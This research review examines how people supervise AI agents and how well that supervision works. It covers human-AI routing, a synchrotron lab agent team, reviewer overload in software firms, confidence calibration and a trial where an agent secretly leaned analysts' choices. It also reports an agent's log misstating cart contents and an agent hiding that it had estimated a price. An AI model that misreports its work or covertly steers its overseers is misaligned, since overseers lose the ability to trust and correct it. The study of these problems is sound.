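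The two kinds of change cancel out if the goal is to get as many correct answers as possible from the workers, but not if the workers are there to catch an AI's mistakes. The AI would have given the additional correct answers anyway, while the lost ones are those a person is there to supply when the AI is wrong.

The pattern also appeared when people judged detailed plans for a household robot. Without help, they misjudged 10.3% of the unsafe plans. This rose to 18.8% with candidate answers and 15.1% with smaller questions. Assistance also made people more accurate on the safe plans, so it reduced false alarms but increased over-reliance. However, only 11 people judged the plans without help, so a few unusually careful workers could have made the unassisted group look better.

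Each kind of assistance showed people answers before they had formed their own. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, people who picked from the list rarely chose the right one (11% of the time on the questions about deception). People were supposed to handle the parts where Gemini had low confidence, but on the questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers, leaving people mostly to review its work.

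Shi and colleagues can't show that assistance caused the changes, because they have no record of assigning people to the conditions at random. Each kind of assistance also used a different model, so the effect of the method can't be separated from that of the model. In addition, the assistants could not search the web, while the versions that answered alone could do so on two of the datasets. This may help explain the worst result for candidate answers, a drop of 26.3 points on factual questions. On questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently, however, accuracy was more than 30 points higher with both kinds of assistance.

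### Why merging the judgements added little

People and AI made many of their mistakes on different questions. Sonnet alone answered 65.3% of the questions correctly, and unassisted people were right on another 12.7% that Sonnet got wrong. A team that always chose the right answer when either side had one would therefore score 78.0%, a large gain over Sonnet alone, without either side improving.

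The researchers tested *routing*, in which a rule chooses between the person's answer and the AI's for each question. Some rules chose the answer given with more confidence, while others used the person's answer only when the AI's confidence was low. The researchers tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of person with model. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, average accuracy was 0.3 points below that of the better of the two alone. Some pairings did better. One rule for Sonnet and unassisted people raised accuracy on the test questions from 67.0% to 67.9%, but choosing perfectly between their answers would have raised it to 79.1%.

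Part of the reason is that confidence was only loosely related to being right. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, Sonnet's stated confidence would be higher for the right one about 73% of the time, and Gemini's 68% of the time. For the people, whose confidence was measured by how much the three of them agreed, the figure was 64%. Chance would give 50%. Calibrating the scores doesn't solve this, because calibrated scores can still be higher for many wrong answers than for right ones.

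The AI's most confident errors are especially hard to route to a person. Shi and colleagues asked the model each question five times and measured its confidence by how much its answers agreed. On unsafe robot plans, Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer all five times while all three people gave the right one. Both sides then counted as fully confident, and the rule for choosing between them settled ties in favour of the AI. This tie-break lost 39 corrections with Sonnet and 18 with Gemini.

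Sending more questions to people corrected some of the AI's errors but added human ones. One rule chose the human answer in 83 more cases than simply comparing confidence did, which corrected 17 of Sonnet's errors and introduced 16 new ones. With Gemini, the same kind of rule always chose the AI's answer, which avoided adding human mistakes but missed all 418 available corrections.

When people see candidate answers, the share of all questions on which they are right and Sonnet alone is wrong falls from 12.7% to about 7.1%. Even someone who always picked the better of the two answers would then be right on only about 72.4% of questions. An organisation that wants to combine the two judgements therefore loses some of the possible gain if the person sees the AI's answer first. Some of the questions ask which of two replies a user preferred, and for these it is less clear what counts as right.

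### One scientist and a team of agents

In both studies so far, the agent's work did not change while people judged it. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) examined errors in work that was under way. A single scientist directed a team of agents through three experiments, which used intense X-rays from a synchrotron in New York State to map how tiny particles pack together in thin films. One agent, the Team Lead, turned the scientist's goals into tasks. Four specialised agents ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next, and produced plots and reports.

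The team kept a full record of its messages. Afterwards, a language model searched the record for corrections and identified who had introduced each error, who had caught it and who had fixed it.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised agents' errors that the scientist caught | 3 of 24 (12%) | 8 of 64 (12%) | 15 of 57 (26%) |
| Team Lead's errors that the scientist caught | 12 of 53 (23%) | 4 of 73 (5%) | 11 of 64 (17%) |
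| Errors that the scientist introduced | 5 | 9 | 7 |

Agents caught most of the errors, including many of their own. The scientist tended to notice problems that required scientific judgement or that showed up in a plot. For example, the scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted towards regions with the wrong packing pattern, and that the analysis had assigned directions to particles where the data contained no valid signal. The agents more often found faults by reading code and logs.

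One error shows how a team can divide the four steps. The scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart. The Team Lead confirmed that the setting was in place but did not check the result, so it missed that the setting had no effect. Without reading any code, the scientist saw on a plot that the points still lay on a grid 0.05 mm apart, and the agent in charge of choosing positions then corrected its program. Across the three experiments, between 59% and 68% of corrections involved more than one member of the team, and the record lists only one fix by the scientist.

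These percentages count only errors that somebody caught, so they are not repair rates. If any went unnoticed, the scientist's true share of the specialised agents' errors is lower than 12% or 26%. In the programming study, by contrast, the researchers had planted the defects and so knew about every miss.

The sample is also very small, with one scientist, one instrument and three experiments. The figures of 12%, 12% and 26% rest on 26 catches in total. The rise in the last experiment may reflect chance or a different mix of problems, so it doesn't show that the scientist had become better at supervising. A language model assigned the labels, and a human annotator who reviewed 21 of the corrections agreed with the full account of who did what in 18 of them.

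The scientist's own 21 errors were mostly slips and rough estimates. The scientist named the wrong data folder, gave a value that was off by a factor of ten, gave an inaccurate distance between the sample and the detector, and said that no data existed when the files were already on disk. Counting spoiled outputs would miss this source of damage, because the errors were in what the scientist told the agents. The agents caught 19 of the 21 errors. They could check the scientist's statements against files on disk, calibration data and known physical values, whereas an agent has nothing to check against when a traveller names the wrong day for a flight.

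## Cognitive load: what supervising an agent demands

Most of the programmers who missed silent defects did look for faults, and looking takes mental effort, so cognitive load may be one reason for low repair rates. It might also raise damage rates if people change work they haven't had the energy to understand.

### What the load questionnaire can show

Sandra Hart developed the NASA-TLX questionnaire at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. Its six subscales cover mental demand, physical demand, time demand, effort, frustration and the person's own performance. The overall score, which NASA describes as a subjective measure of workload, is a weighted average of the six ratings. According to *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database of research questionnaires, the three "demand" subscales concern what the task imposes on a person, and the other three concern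 how the person interacts with the task.

If people report a higher load with one interface than with another, the first probably felt harder to use, but the score doesn't show why. One person may have worked hard comparing every price with the request, which could expose an error, while another worked just as hard looking for the right screenshot. Low scores are ambiguous too, because someone who approves everything without reading it will find supervision easy. People also rate their own performance, so someone who misses an error may report having done well, which lowers the score further.

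### Three demands on the supervisor

To understand the plan, people have to work out what the agent will do and what the plan leaves out. In the currency task, for example, they had to realise that a step with two transactions would produce only one action.

A person who checks each action must repeatedly compare what the agent does with the request. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the material to check includes the agent's reasoning, the tools it picks, the details it passes to them and the messages between its components. To approve an action properly, the person also has to remember the earlier steps and foresee the action's consequences.

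People often do something else while an agent works, and returning to the task is a separate demand. They have to recall what they asked for and work out what has happened since.

| Demand | How it could lower the repair rate | How it could raise the damage rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the plan | A flaw that appears only in execution goes unnoticed | The person deletes a step whose purpose they don't see | The plan-editing experiment measured missed flaws, spoiled plans and a higher load, but not whether the load caused the mistakes |
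| Checking each action | The person skims, or approves without reading | The person misreads a correct action and replaces it | Studies have measured missed errors and thinner review; the effect on damage is inferred |
| Returning after other work | The person misses what the agent did in the meantime | The person corrects the agent from an outdated memory of the task | Interviews only; both effects are inferred |

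A heavy load can make a team worse than its agent alone when the supervisor no longer finds the hidden errors but still changes whatever looks odd. A supervisor too tired to read anything changes nothing, so the team does exactly as well as the agent alone. Suppose that fatigue halves the repair rate from 0.40 to 0.20 and leaves the damage rate at 0.05. The break-even accuracy then falls from 0.89 to 0.80, so the supervisor now also worsens the results of agents whose accuracy is between those two figures. These figures are invented, and the studies below don't measure both rates at different levels of load.

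### Twelve people supervising three tasks at once

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied how people check an agent's work in three studies. Each had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company who had experience with agents. In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI, the browser agent described earlier, for three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

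Excluding runs that hit a time limit or a technical fault, the person and the agent together got the pizza task wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipe task in 5 of 10 and the aquarium task in 10 of 12. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, although the browser showed only two.

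Some participants chose not to check even when they had doubts. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

Eight of the twelve participants wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else. But nine found its record wordy, repetitive or hard to follow, and one said that after missing the moment to check, "it's hard for me to go back". Four wanted to return to the step with the error, change it and let the agent continue from there. Everyone supervised several tasks, and the researchers didn't measure cognitive load, so the study can't show how many errors people missed because they were dividing their attention between tasks.

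### Did a better display help people find errors?

The record was too long to read, so the researchers tried shorter ones. In the second study, twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, judged whether an agent's finished answers were correct. They used three designs:

| Design | What it showed | Correct judgements when the answer was wrong | Correct judgements when the answer was right | Average time |
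|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short written justification linked to screenshots | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Each design came with different questions, which may explain some of the differences in results. Still, participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did worst. Six of the twelve accepted a wrong answer with at least one of the designs because the agent's process looked reasonable. A summary of the steps makes the agent's approach easy to understand, but it can hide a mistake in how a step was carried out. The specification drew attention to the result instead. Participants found the specification harder to connect with what the agent had done, and they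 went back to the full record more often.

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist and the assumptions into the full record. Clicking on a requirement took the person to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the standard one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web themselves. The agent ran on GPT-5, a much stronger model than the one in the second study.

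| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when missing a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

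(The counts follow from the percentages and averages in the paper.)

People caught the same number of wrong answers with the new display as with the old one. All of the slight gain in accuracy came from people accepting two right answers they would otherwise have rejected. They also seem to have worked a little faster and felt more confident, most noticeably when they were wrong. These differences are uncertain. Only the rise in confidence among people who missed an error has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, and it barely does (0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations). With just 24 wrong answers per display, the study could also have missed a moderate improvement in catching errors.

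The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers prepared it by hand to imitate an automatic system, and they followed the agent's record even where it was false, so a requirement could have a green tick even though the agent had never met it. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check. Nine of them checked things such as the arithmetic, which can be correct even if one of the prices is wrong.

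People could redo the search themselves in both conditions, which may have narrowed the difference between the results. Several participants said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, so the new display might help more when people have less time or patience. But five participants still found the amount to verify overwhelming, and without a measure of load, we can't tell from the 12 seconds saved whether the work became easier.

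### When reviewers can't keep up

A clearer display can't help if nobody has time to open the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of *pull requests* they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before the developer merges it.

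By the end of the period, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and it attributed about 90% of them to AI. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
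| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. Reviewers seem to have a fixed capacity for detailed review, with the extra work going to quick approvals and to machines. A silent approval doesn't prove careless reading, since good code may need no comment. The study also didn't measure mental effort, so it shows a shortage of review but can't show whether reviewers were tired.

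Code quality did not obviously fall with the thinner review. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught the errors that people no longer looked for, or people may not have been catching many before. But the researchers warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The measures are better evidence against a sudden drop in quality than against a slow one.

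Data from a larger sample are less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites figures from Faros AI, a company that collects data on software teams. Across 22,000 developers, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than productivity. These are a vendor's figures reported second-hand, and they don't show that overloaded reviewers caused the bugs, but they make it risky to generalise from one company whose reversals stayed flat.

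How much of their day developers spend checking AI output is less clear. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) analysed screen recordings of 44 tasks on which experienced programmers could use AI. The programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, or roughly 11 minutes of a two-hour task. The total time spent checking was higher, because the researchers counted testing and debugging separately. Three quarters of the programmers said they read every line the AI wrote, which becomes harder as agents write more.

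The follow-up by METR (2026), the research organisation behind the trial, doesn't provide a newer figure. Some developers worked on an unrelated task while an agent was running and then struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR considers the time measurements unreliable for people who use several agents at once. Switching between tasks therefore makes the burden of supervision harder to measure, and may also add to it.

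### The irony of automation

Psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline. Automation takes over the routine cases that gave the operator practice. The operator must still handle the rare and difficult cases, but with less practice and less knowledge of what the system has been doing.

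Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents reproduce this problem, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". The person has to pursue their own goal while supervising the agent. Repeated requests for approval wear down their attention, and delegating the work gives them fewer chances to gather evidence and reason through a problem. Developers mostly judge agents by speed, accuracy and output, not by how well a person can supervise them.

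Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies use people's reactions to train and evaluate their models. If tired supervisors approve output because it sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on those approvals will reward more output like it, and the next model's mistakes will be harder to notice. Each step is plausible, but the paper presents the loop as a risk, not as something anyone has observed in full.

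### Is there evidence of lasting skill loss?

The argument combines fading attention with loss of skill, though a break might restore attention but would not restore skill. There is some evidence that attention fades in people who work with agents. In the silent-defect study, programmers repaired far fewer defects after the agent had just produced correct code, and people repairing agents' plans checked less carefully as their session went on. Both findings come from a handful of people within a single session.

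To show lasting skill loss, researchers would have to test people without AI, let some of them delegate the work for months while others carried on unaided, and then test everyone again without AI. None of the experiments with agents described so far did this. Mitchell and colleagues cite work on deskilling and weaker critical thinking in other settings, but much of the evidence they give for recent AI systems measures something else:

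- They cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. That is a difference in brain activity, which doesn't establish that the same people later write or judge essays worse on their own.
- Developers describe supervising coding agents as stultifying. Boredom can weaken attention, but a bored expert is still an expert.
- Developers who feel distant from code an agent wrote have trouble fixing even simple faults in it. They may simply not know that code, as with code written by a colleague, and still be as good at programming as before.

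In the silent-defect study, people with more experience of AI agents were no worse at finding defects, which is weak evidence against lasting skill loss. But they had chosen how much to use agents, so the heavy users may have been more skilled to begin with, which could hide a loss. Such loss among people who supervise agents is therefore a reasonable worry that still lacks a direct test. If it does happen, supervisors would probably repair fewer defects, since the more skilled programmers in that study repaired more of them. Mitchell and colleagues also worry about people who delegate from the start and never acquire the skill, whom a study of experienced workers would miss.

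One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is still running. They add that agents are changing faster than people can study the effects. That is a good reason not to count on people adapting, but it doesn't show that they won't.

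### Fewer checks in better places

If constant checking exhausts people, developers could ask for checks only on actions that matter. Mitchell and colleagues themselves support this. They treat expert attention as scarce and suggest setting limits within which the agent may act alone, using software to check whatever requires no judgement, and showing the person a complete unit of work instead of each small step.

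In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 1,000 actions, 50 of them wrong. About 200 of the actions have serious consequences, including 40 of the wrong ones. A supervisor who rushes through all 1,000 fixes 20% of the errors but spoils 1% of the correct actions, which makes 10 fixes and about 10 new errors. If the supervisor checks only the 200 and has more time for each, they fix 40% of the errors there and still spoil 1% of the correct actions, which makes 16 fixes and about 2 new errors. The team is left with about 36 errors instead of about 50, and the supervisor does a fifth of the checks.

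The gain depends on checking the actions most likely to contain errors. If they were spread evenly, the 200 checked actions would contain only 10 errors, and the careful supervisor would fix 4 of them. The example also assumes that people use the time they save to check more carefully, but the interface studies give little support for that assumption.

Fewer checks also shift some of the load instead of removing it. The longer an agent works alone, the more a person has to reconstruct when they return, and participants in the first interface study already found that difficult. Long gaps also give the person less practice, which is the problem Bainbridge originally described. Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose combining fewer checks with breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI. They don't test this combination, and they acknowledge early evidence that people dislike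 systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. An office could then measure its supervisors' detection rate and see whether it falls over a long shift or a year. If the office also recorded how often supervisors changed output known to be correct, it could tell whether a lighter load had made their corrections better or just less frequent. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. An employer could use the results to judge staff instead of improving the checks.

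## Confidence: when people defer and when they override

A supervisor who notices something odd in an agent's work still has to decide whether to change it. That decision depends partly on how sure they feel, and people can feel sure or unsure about several things at once.

Suppose an agent books a flight for Thursday, but the traveller thinks the meeting is on Wednesday. *Confidence in the agent's output* is how sure the traveller is that this ticket is right. *Self-confidence* is how sure they are of their own judgement, in this case that the meeting is on Wednesday. *Trust* in agents is a general attitude the traveller brings to every task. The traveller can doubt this ticket despite trusting agents, or may keep it despite distrusting them because they aren't sure of the date.

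People can rely heavily on an AI's advice without doubting themselves. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) measured people's confidence in themselves and in an AI before and after tasks on which a randomly chosen group received the AI's advice. That group gained more confidence in themselves than those who received no advice. People who relied more on the advice also gained more confidence in both themselves and the AI, however confident they had been at the start.

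People often have little basis for their confidence in an agent's output. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which AI agents traded goods for 69 Anthropic employees. In two of its four parallel runs, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. When the same item sold once through each model, Opus got $3.64 more on average. A broken folding bike sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Employees with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage, and they had no second deal to compare with their own at the time.

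### Sure but wrong, right but unsure

In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 bookings and gets 900 right. Its supervisor disagrees with 150 of them, rightly in 60 cases and wrongly in 90. The supervisor overrules the agent when sure and defers when unsure:

| | Sure, so overrules | Unsure, so defers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right, agent wrong | 40 errors repaired | 20 errors left in place |
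| Supervisor wrong, agent right | 30 right bookings spoiled | 60 right bookings kept |

The team gets 910 bookings right, 10 more than the agent alone. Misplaced self-confidence causes the 30 spoiled bookings, and misplaced doubt leaves 20 errors that the supervisor could have repaired. The supervisor never notices the agent's other 40 errors.

Encouraging the supervisor to be more assertive would make the team worse. If half of the doubtful judgements in each row became sure, the supervisor would repair 10 more errors but spoil 30 more correct bookings, and the total would fall to 890. Making the supervisor more timid would also hurt. If half of the sure judgements became doubtful, the total would fall to 905. To improve the team, the supervisor has to become surer when right and less sure when wrong.

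*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) estimates how much changing people's self-confidence could improve their decisions when an AI gives them recommendations. It found that self-confidence was key to whether people accepted the recommendations. With perfect control over self-confidence, performance could improve by 47.6% through less under-reliance and by 51.6% through less over-reliance, but the paper calls such control unrealistic. A system would also need to determine whether a recommendation was right before it could choose whether to raise or lower the person's confidence, and if it could do that, it could correct the recommendation instead.

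Another approach is to help people judge their own reliability. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports three studies. The first examined whether people whose self-confidence matched their accuracy also relied on an AI more appropriately. The second compared three ways of calibrating self-confidence, and the third added calibration to decisions made with an AI and found both advantages and limitations. This method requires a record of how often the person has been right on similar questions, but nobody has to know in advance which recommendation is wrong.

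### How an AI changes people's confidence

Calibration may not last if the AI itself shifts people's confidence. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's self-confidence moves towards the confidence an AI expresses, and that the change persists after they stop working with the AI. If their accuracy stays the same, this shift changes how well calibrated they are. For example, someone who is right 60% of the time and 60% confident is perfectly calibrated. If working with a very confident AI raises their confidence to 75%, they become overconfident. The same rise would improve the calibration of someone who was right 75% of the time but had felt only 60% sure.

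People's confidence can even rise as their accuracy falls. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, with 3,132 participants. Participants answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. Those who saw an AI's suggestions, all deliberately wrong, chose that option much less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalizing wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly. Because every suggestion was wrong, the experiments show how far bad advice can mislead people, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

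Several researchers suspect that AI also leads people to overrate their own results. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a paper by Fernandes and colleagues whose title describes a "disconnect between performance and metacognition" (people's awareness of their own thinking).

People sometimes underrate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test, and on average they scored higher than they had predicted in all five experimental conditions. The average gap was 0.93 points for people who had worked without AI and 0.53 for those who had used it without further support. The largest possible gap was six points. The differences between conditions could be due to chance.

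The experiment also measured whether people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Whereas the predictions show whether people are too confident overall, this measure shows whether their confidence could help them choose which answers to change. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, that person would be more confident in the right one about 75% of the time without AI and 70% of the time with it. This difference could also be due to chance.

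### What a fall in confidence means

In the plan-editing experiment, people who took part in the agent's work were less confident than those who left everything to the agent. Lower confidence may do harm if it leads people to spend time on work that is already good, or to change it. But someone who has just watched an agent choose the wrong route has good reason to be less confident, and may look more carefully next time.

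Average confidence can't distinguish these cases. Suppose that an agent is right half the time and that involvement lowers people's average confidence in its outputs from 80% to 60%. Very different changes could produce that fall:

| | Confidence when the agent is right | Confidence when the agent is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before involvement | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| People learn to recognise faults | 80% | 40% | 60% |
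| People doubt everything more | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| People doubt the wrong things | 50% | 70% | 60% |

The agent succeeds only 50% of the time, so people who become more doubtful of all its outputs are being more realistic. But their confidence still doesn't help them decide which outputs to correct. If they start to act on every doubt, they may do more damage than before.

To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to have people rate their confidence in each output before changing it, then record whether the output was right and what they did next. The last record matters because doubt affects the output only if it leads to a change. A second group could watch the same faults without being able to intervene. If their confidence fell just as much, seeing the faults would probably explain the drop, but if it fell less, the effort of taking part would be a likelier cause.

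### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin toss

All these comparisons need a right answer, but experts often have to choose between options that are both reasonable. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts still make the important decisions when an agent does the rest of the work. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind that post. Herdağdelen was in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and the other two worked at Anthropic, which makes the agent they tested.

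The 50 participants practiced causal inference, the estimation of cause and effect from data. They had to assess an advisory service for farms in a fictional cooperative and recommend whether to expand or discontinue it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, according to the Chinese news report *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (IT之家, 2026). Participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) on the German site KIberblick.

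*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes four decisions in the analysis, each with two defensible options. Participants could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs. They could compare the farms' productivity levels, adjusted for other differences, or use difference-in-differences, which compares how productivity changed in farms with and without the service. They also had to choose which farms to cover and how to weight the data.

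A coin toss determined which option the agent would favour in each of these decisions and in the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants didn't know that the agent had an assigned preference, or *lean*.

They chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. OBOZ.UA's *Чи може ШІ маніпулювати нашими рішеннями*, a Ukrainian report on the trial, gives the figure for each decision:

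| Decision | Agreement with the agent's lean |
|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | 92% |
| How to weight the data | 90% |
| How to compare farms | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | 81% |

The agent didn't determine all of those choices, because people who ignored it would still have agreed with a coin toss half the time. If nobody opposed the agent just to be contrary, the 14% of choices that went against it imply that about another 14% agreed with it by coincidence, and that its lean determined the remaining 72%. This matches the researchers' estimate that the lean changed the probability of choosing an option by 72 percentage points (p < 0.001).

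Forming an opinion before the agent argued for a side gave participants only limited protection from its influence. Those who had done so switched 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them, the Romanian agency Mediafax reports in *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the influence either, according to IT之家. General trust in AI was again a poor guide to how people responded to a particular output.

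KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This makes the registration a weaker safeguard against choosing a convenient analysis afterwards. But a 72-point effect in a randomized experiment is unlikely to depend on the choice of analysis.

### A weaker effect on the final recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the recommendation. When it favoured expanding the service, 54% of participants recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. The main analysis put the effect at 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069, or 0.037 without adjusting for participants' characteristics. TecnoAndroid notes that both tests were one-sided, and so could detect only an effect in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, so the effect remains uncertain.

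The uncertainty comes partly from the small number of recommendations, since each participant made only one, compared with four analytical decisions. With about 25 people in each randomly assigned group, the gap between groups would have to be roughly 28 points to be significant at the usual threshold in a simple two-sided comparison. The trial could therefore have missed a fairly large effect.

Participants also had more information by then, because they had calculated the service's effect and could compare it with the board's threshold. But the agent had already influenced that calculation. If its preferred measure and method moved the estimate from 2% to 5%, for instance, the participant's recommendation could change even if they ignored everything the agent later said about it.

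An exploratory analysis supports this explanation. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue the service just from which way the agent leaned on the analytical decisions, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. The result needs repeating, but it suggests that a person can keep the final decision and still have little control over what it will be. An organisation that asks for human approval only at the end would miss the agent's influence on the earlier decisions.

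### Whose judgement it felt like

After the task, 52% of those surveyed rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The agent had influenced them about as much as it influenced people who gave it more of the credit, according to OBOZ.UA. Participants who followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the others, Mediafax reports. An employer therefore could not infer from a person's confidence or feeling of ownership that they had judged the matter independently.

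Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. But when they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

People may still have remembered where the arguments came from. An analyst asked to justify a statistical method would normally explain why it suits the data, not who suggested it. Participants may also have found the agent's argument convincing and adopted it. The trial can't show whether they were persuaded or just went along with the agent, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave both possibilities open. In either case, a manager who read only the explanations would have seen little sign of the agent's influence.

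Helping to design an agent may also make people trust it more than they should. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), people helped design agents to represent their preferences, and according to its subtitle, "participation may drive overtrust". The agents matched people's views to varying degrees. They did better in scenarios where people gave similar answers, because an agent could match its owner without knowing much about them. Someone who has spent an hour describing their preferences may reasonably expect the agent to reflect them, but that effort isn't evidence that it does.

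### When no answer is right

The repair and damage rates don't apply to the analysts' decisions. When an analyst switched from yield per hectare to yield relative to costs at the agent's urging, they moved from one defensible choice to another, which neither repaired an error nor caused one. Over-reliance and under-reliance don't apply either because, as Herdağdelen and colleagues explain, both terms presuppose a right answer.

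The researchers randomly assigned which way the agent leaned, so they could measure its influence by how often people would have chosen differently if it had leaned the other way. They also checked whether people's recommendations were consistent with their own estimates. The agent's lean raised the risk of an inconsistent recommendation by an estimated 23 percentage points, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.110).

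In other parts of the analysis, three of the 50 people who used the agent made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who worked without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 minutes without it. According to Mediafax, the researchers warned that the groups weren't comparable, because the 11 had chosen to work without AI and had less experience on average. The agent may well have prevented mistakes, but these figures can't show how many.

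Participants were involved throughout the four analytical decisions and could reject every suggestion, but their involvement changed little. If people deferred this readily when outputs could be right or wrong, they would rarely correct the agent's errors or spoil its correct outputs. The team would then perform much like the agent alone, while also taking up the person's time.

The trial doesn't show that people would defer so readily to a wrong answer. The agent argued honestly for reasonable options, and participants might have resisted a bad argument more. They also had no stake in a fictional cooperative. A manager who knew that land was scarce might insist on yield per hectare whatever the agent said.

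TecnoAndroid objects that a person can follow a convincing and methodologically sound argument without giving up their independence. This is a strong objection for a single analyst. If both options are good, it may be sensible to save time by accepting the agent's choice.

The objection is weaker when many analysts use the same agent, because their agreement may look like independent confirmation. IT之家 reports that the researchers worry shared defaults could create a false consensus. Suppose each of five analysts, working alone, would be equally likely to choose either of two methods. The chance that all five choose the same one is about 6%. If each instead has an 86% chance of choosing the method that the shared agent favors, the chance rises to about 47%. Their agreement would then be much weaker evidence for the method, even though each analyst had made a defensible choice.

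How often this happens outside the laboratory depends on how strongly ordinary agents lean. The researchers strengthened the leans to measure their effect, and tested only one task and one model. But agents can have leans that nobody assigned. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), the model GLM-5.2 analysed the effect of an exposure on disease. Its conclusions differed by 88 percentage points between framings that fitted its prior expectations and those that contradicted them. Telling it exactly which effect to estimate reduced the gap to 72 points, and also pointing out which variables were measured after the exposure reduced it to 54. A person who knows what the analysis should measure can therefore limit the agent's lean by saying so at the start, though more than half of the gap remained here.

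## How much involvement, of what kind, and when

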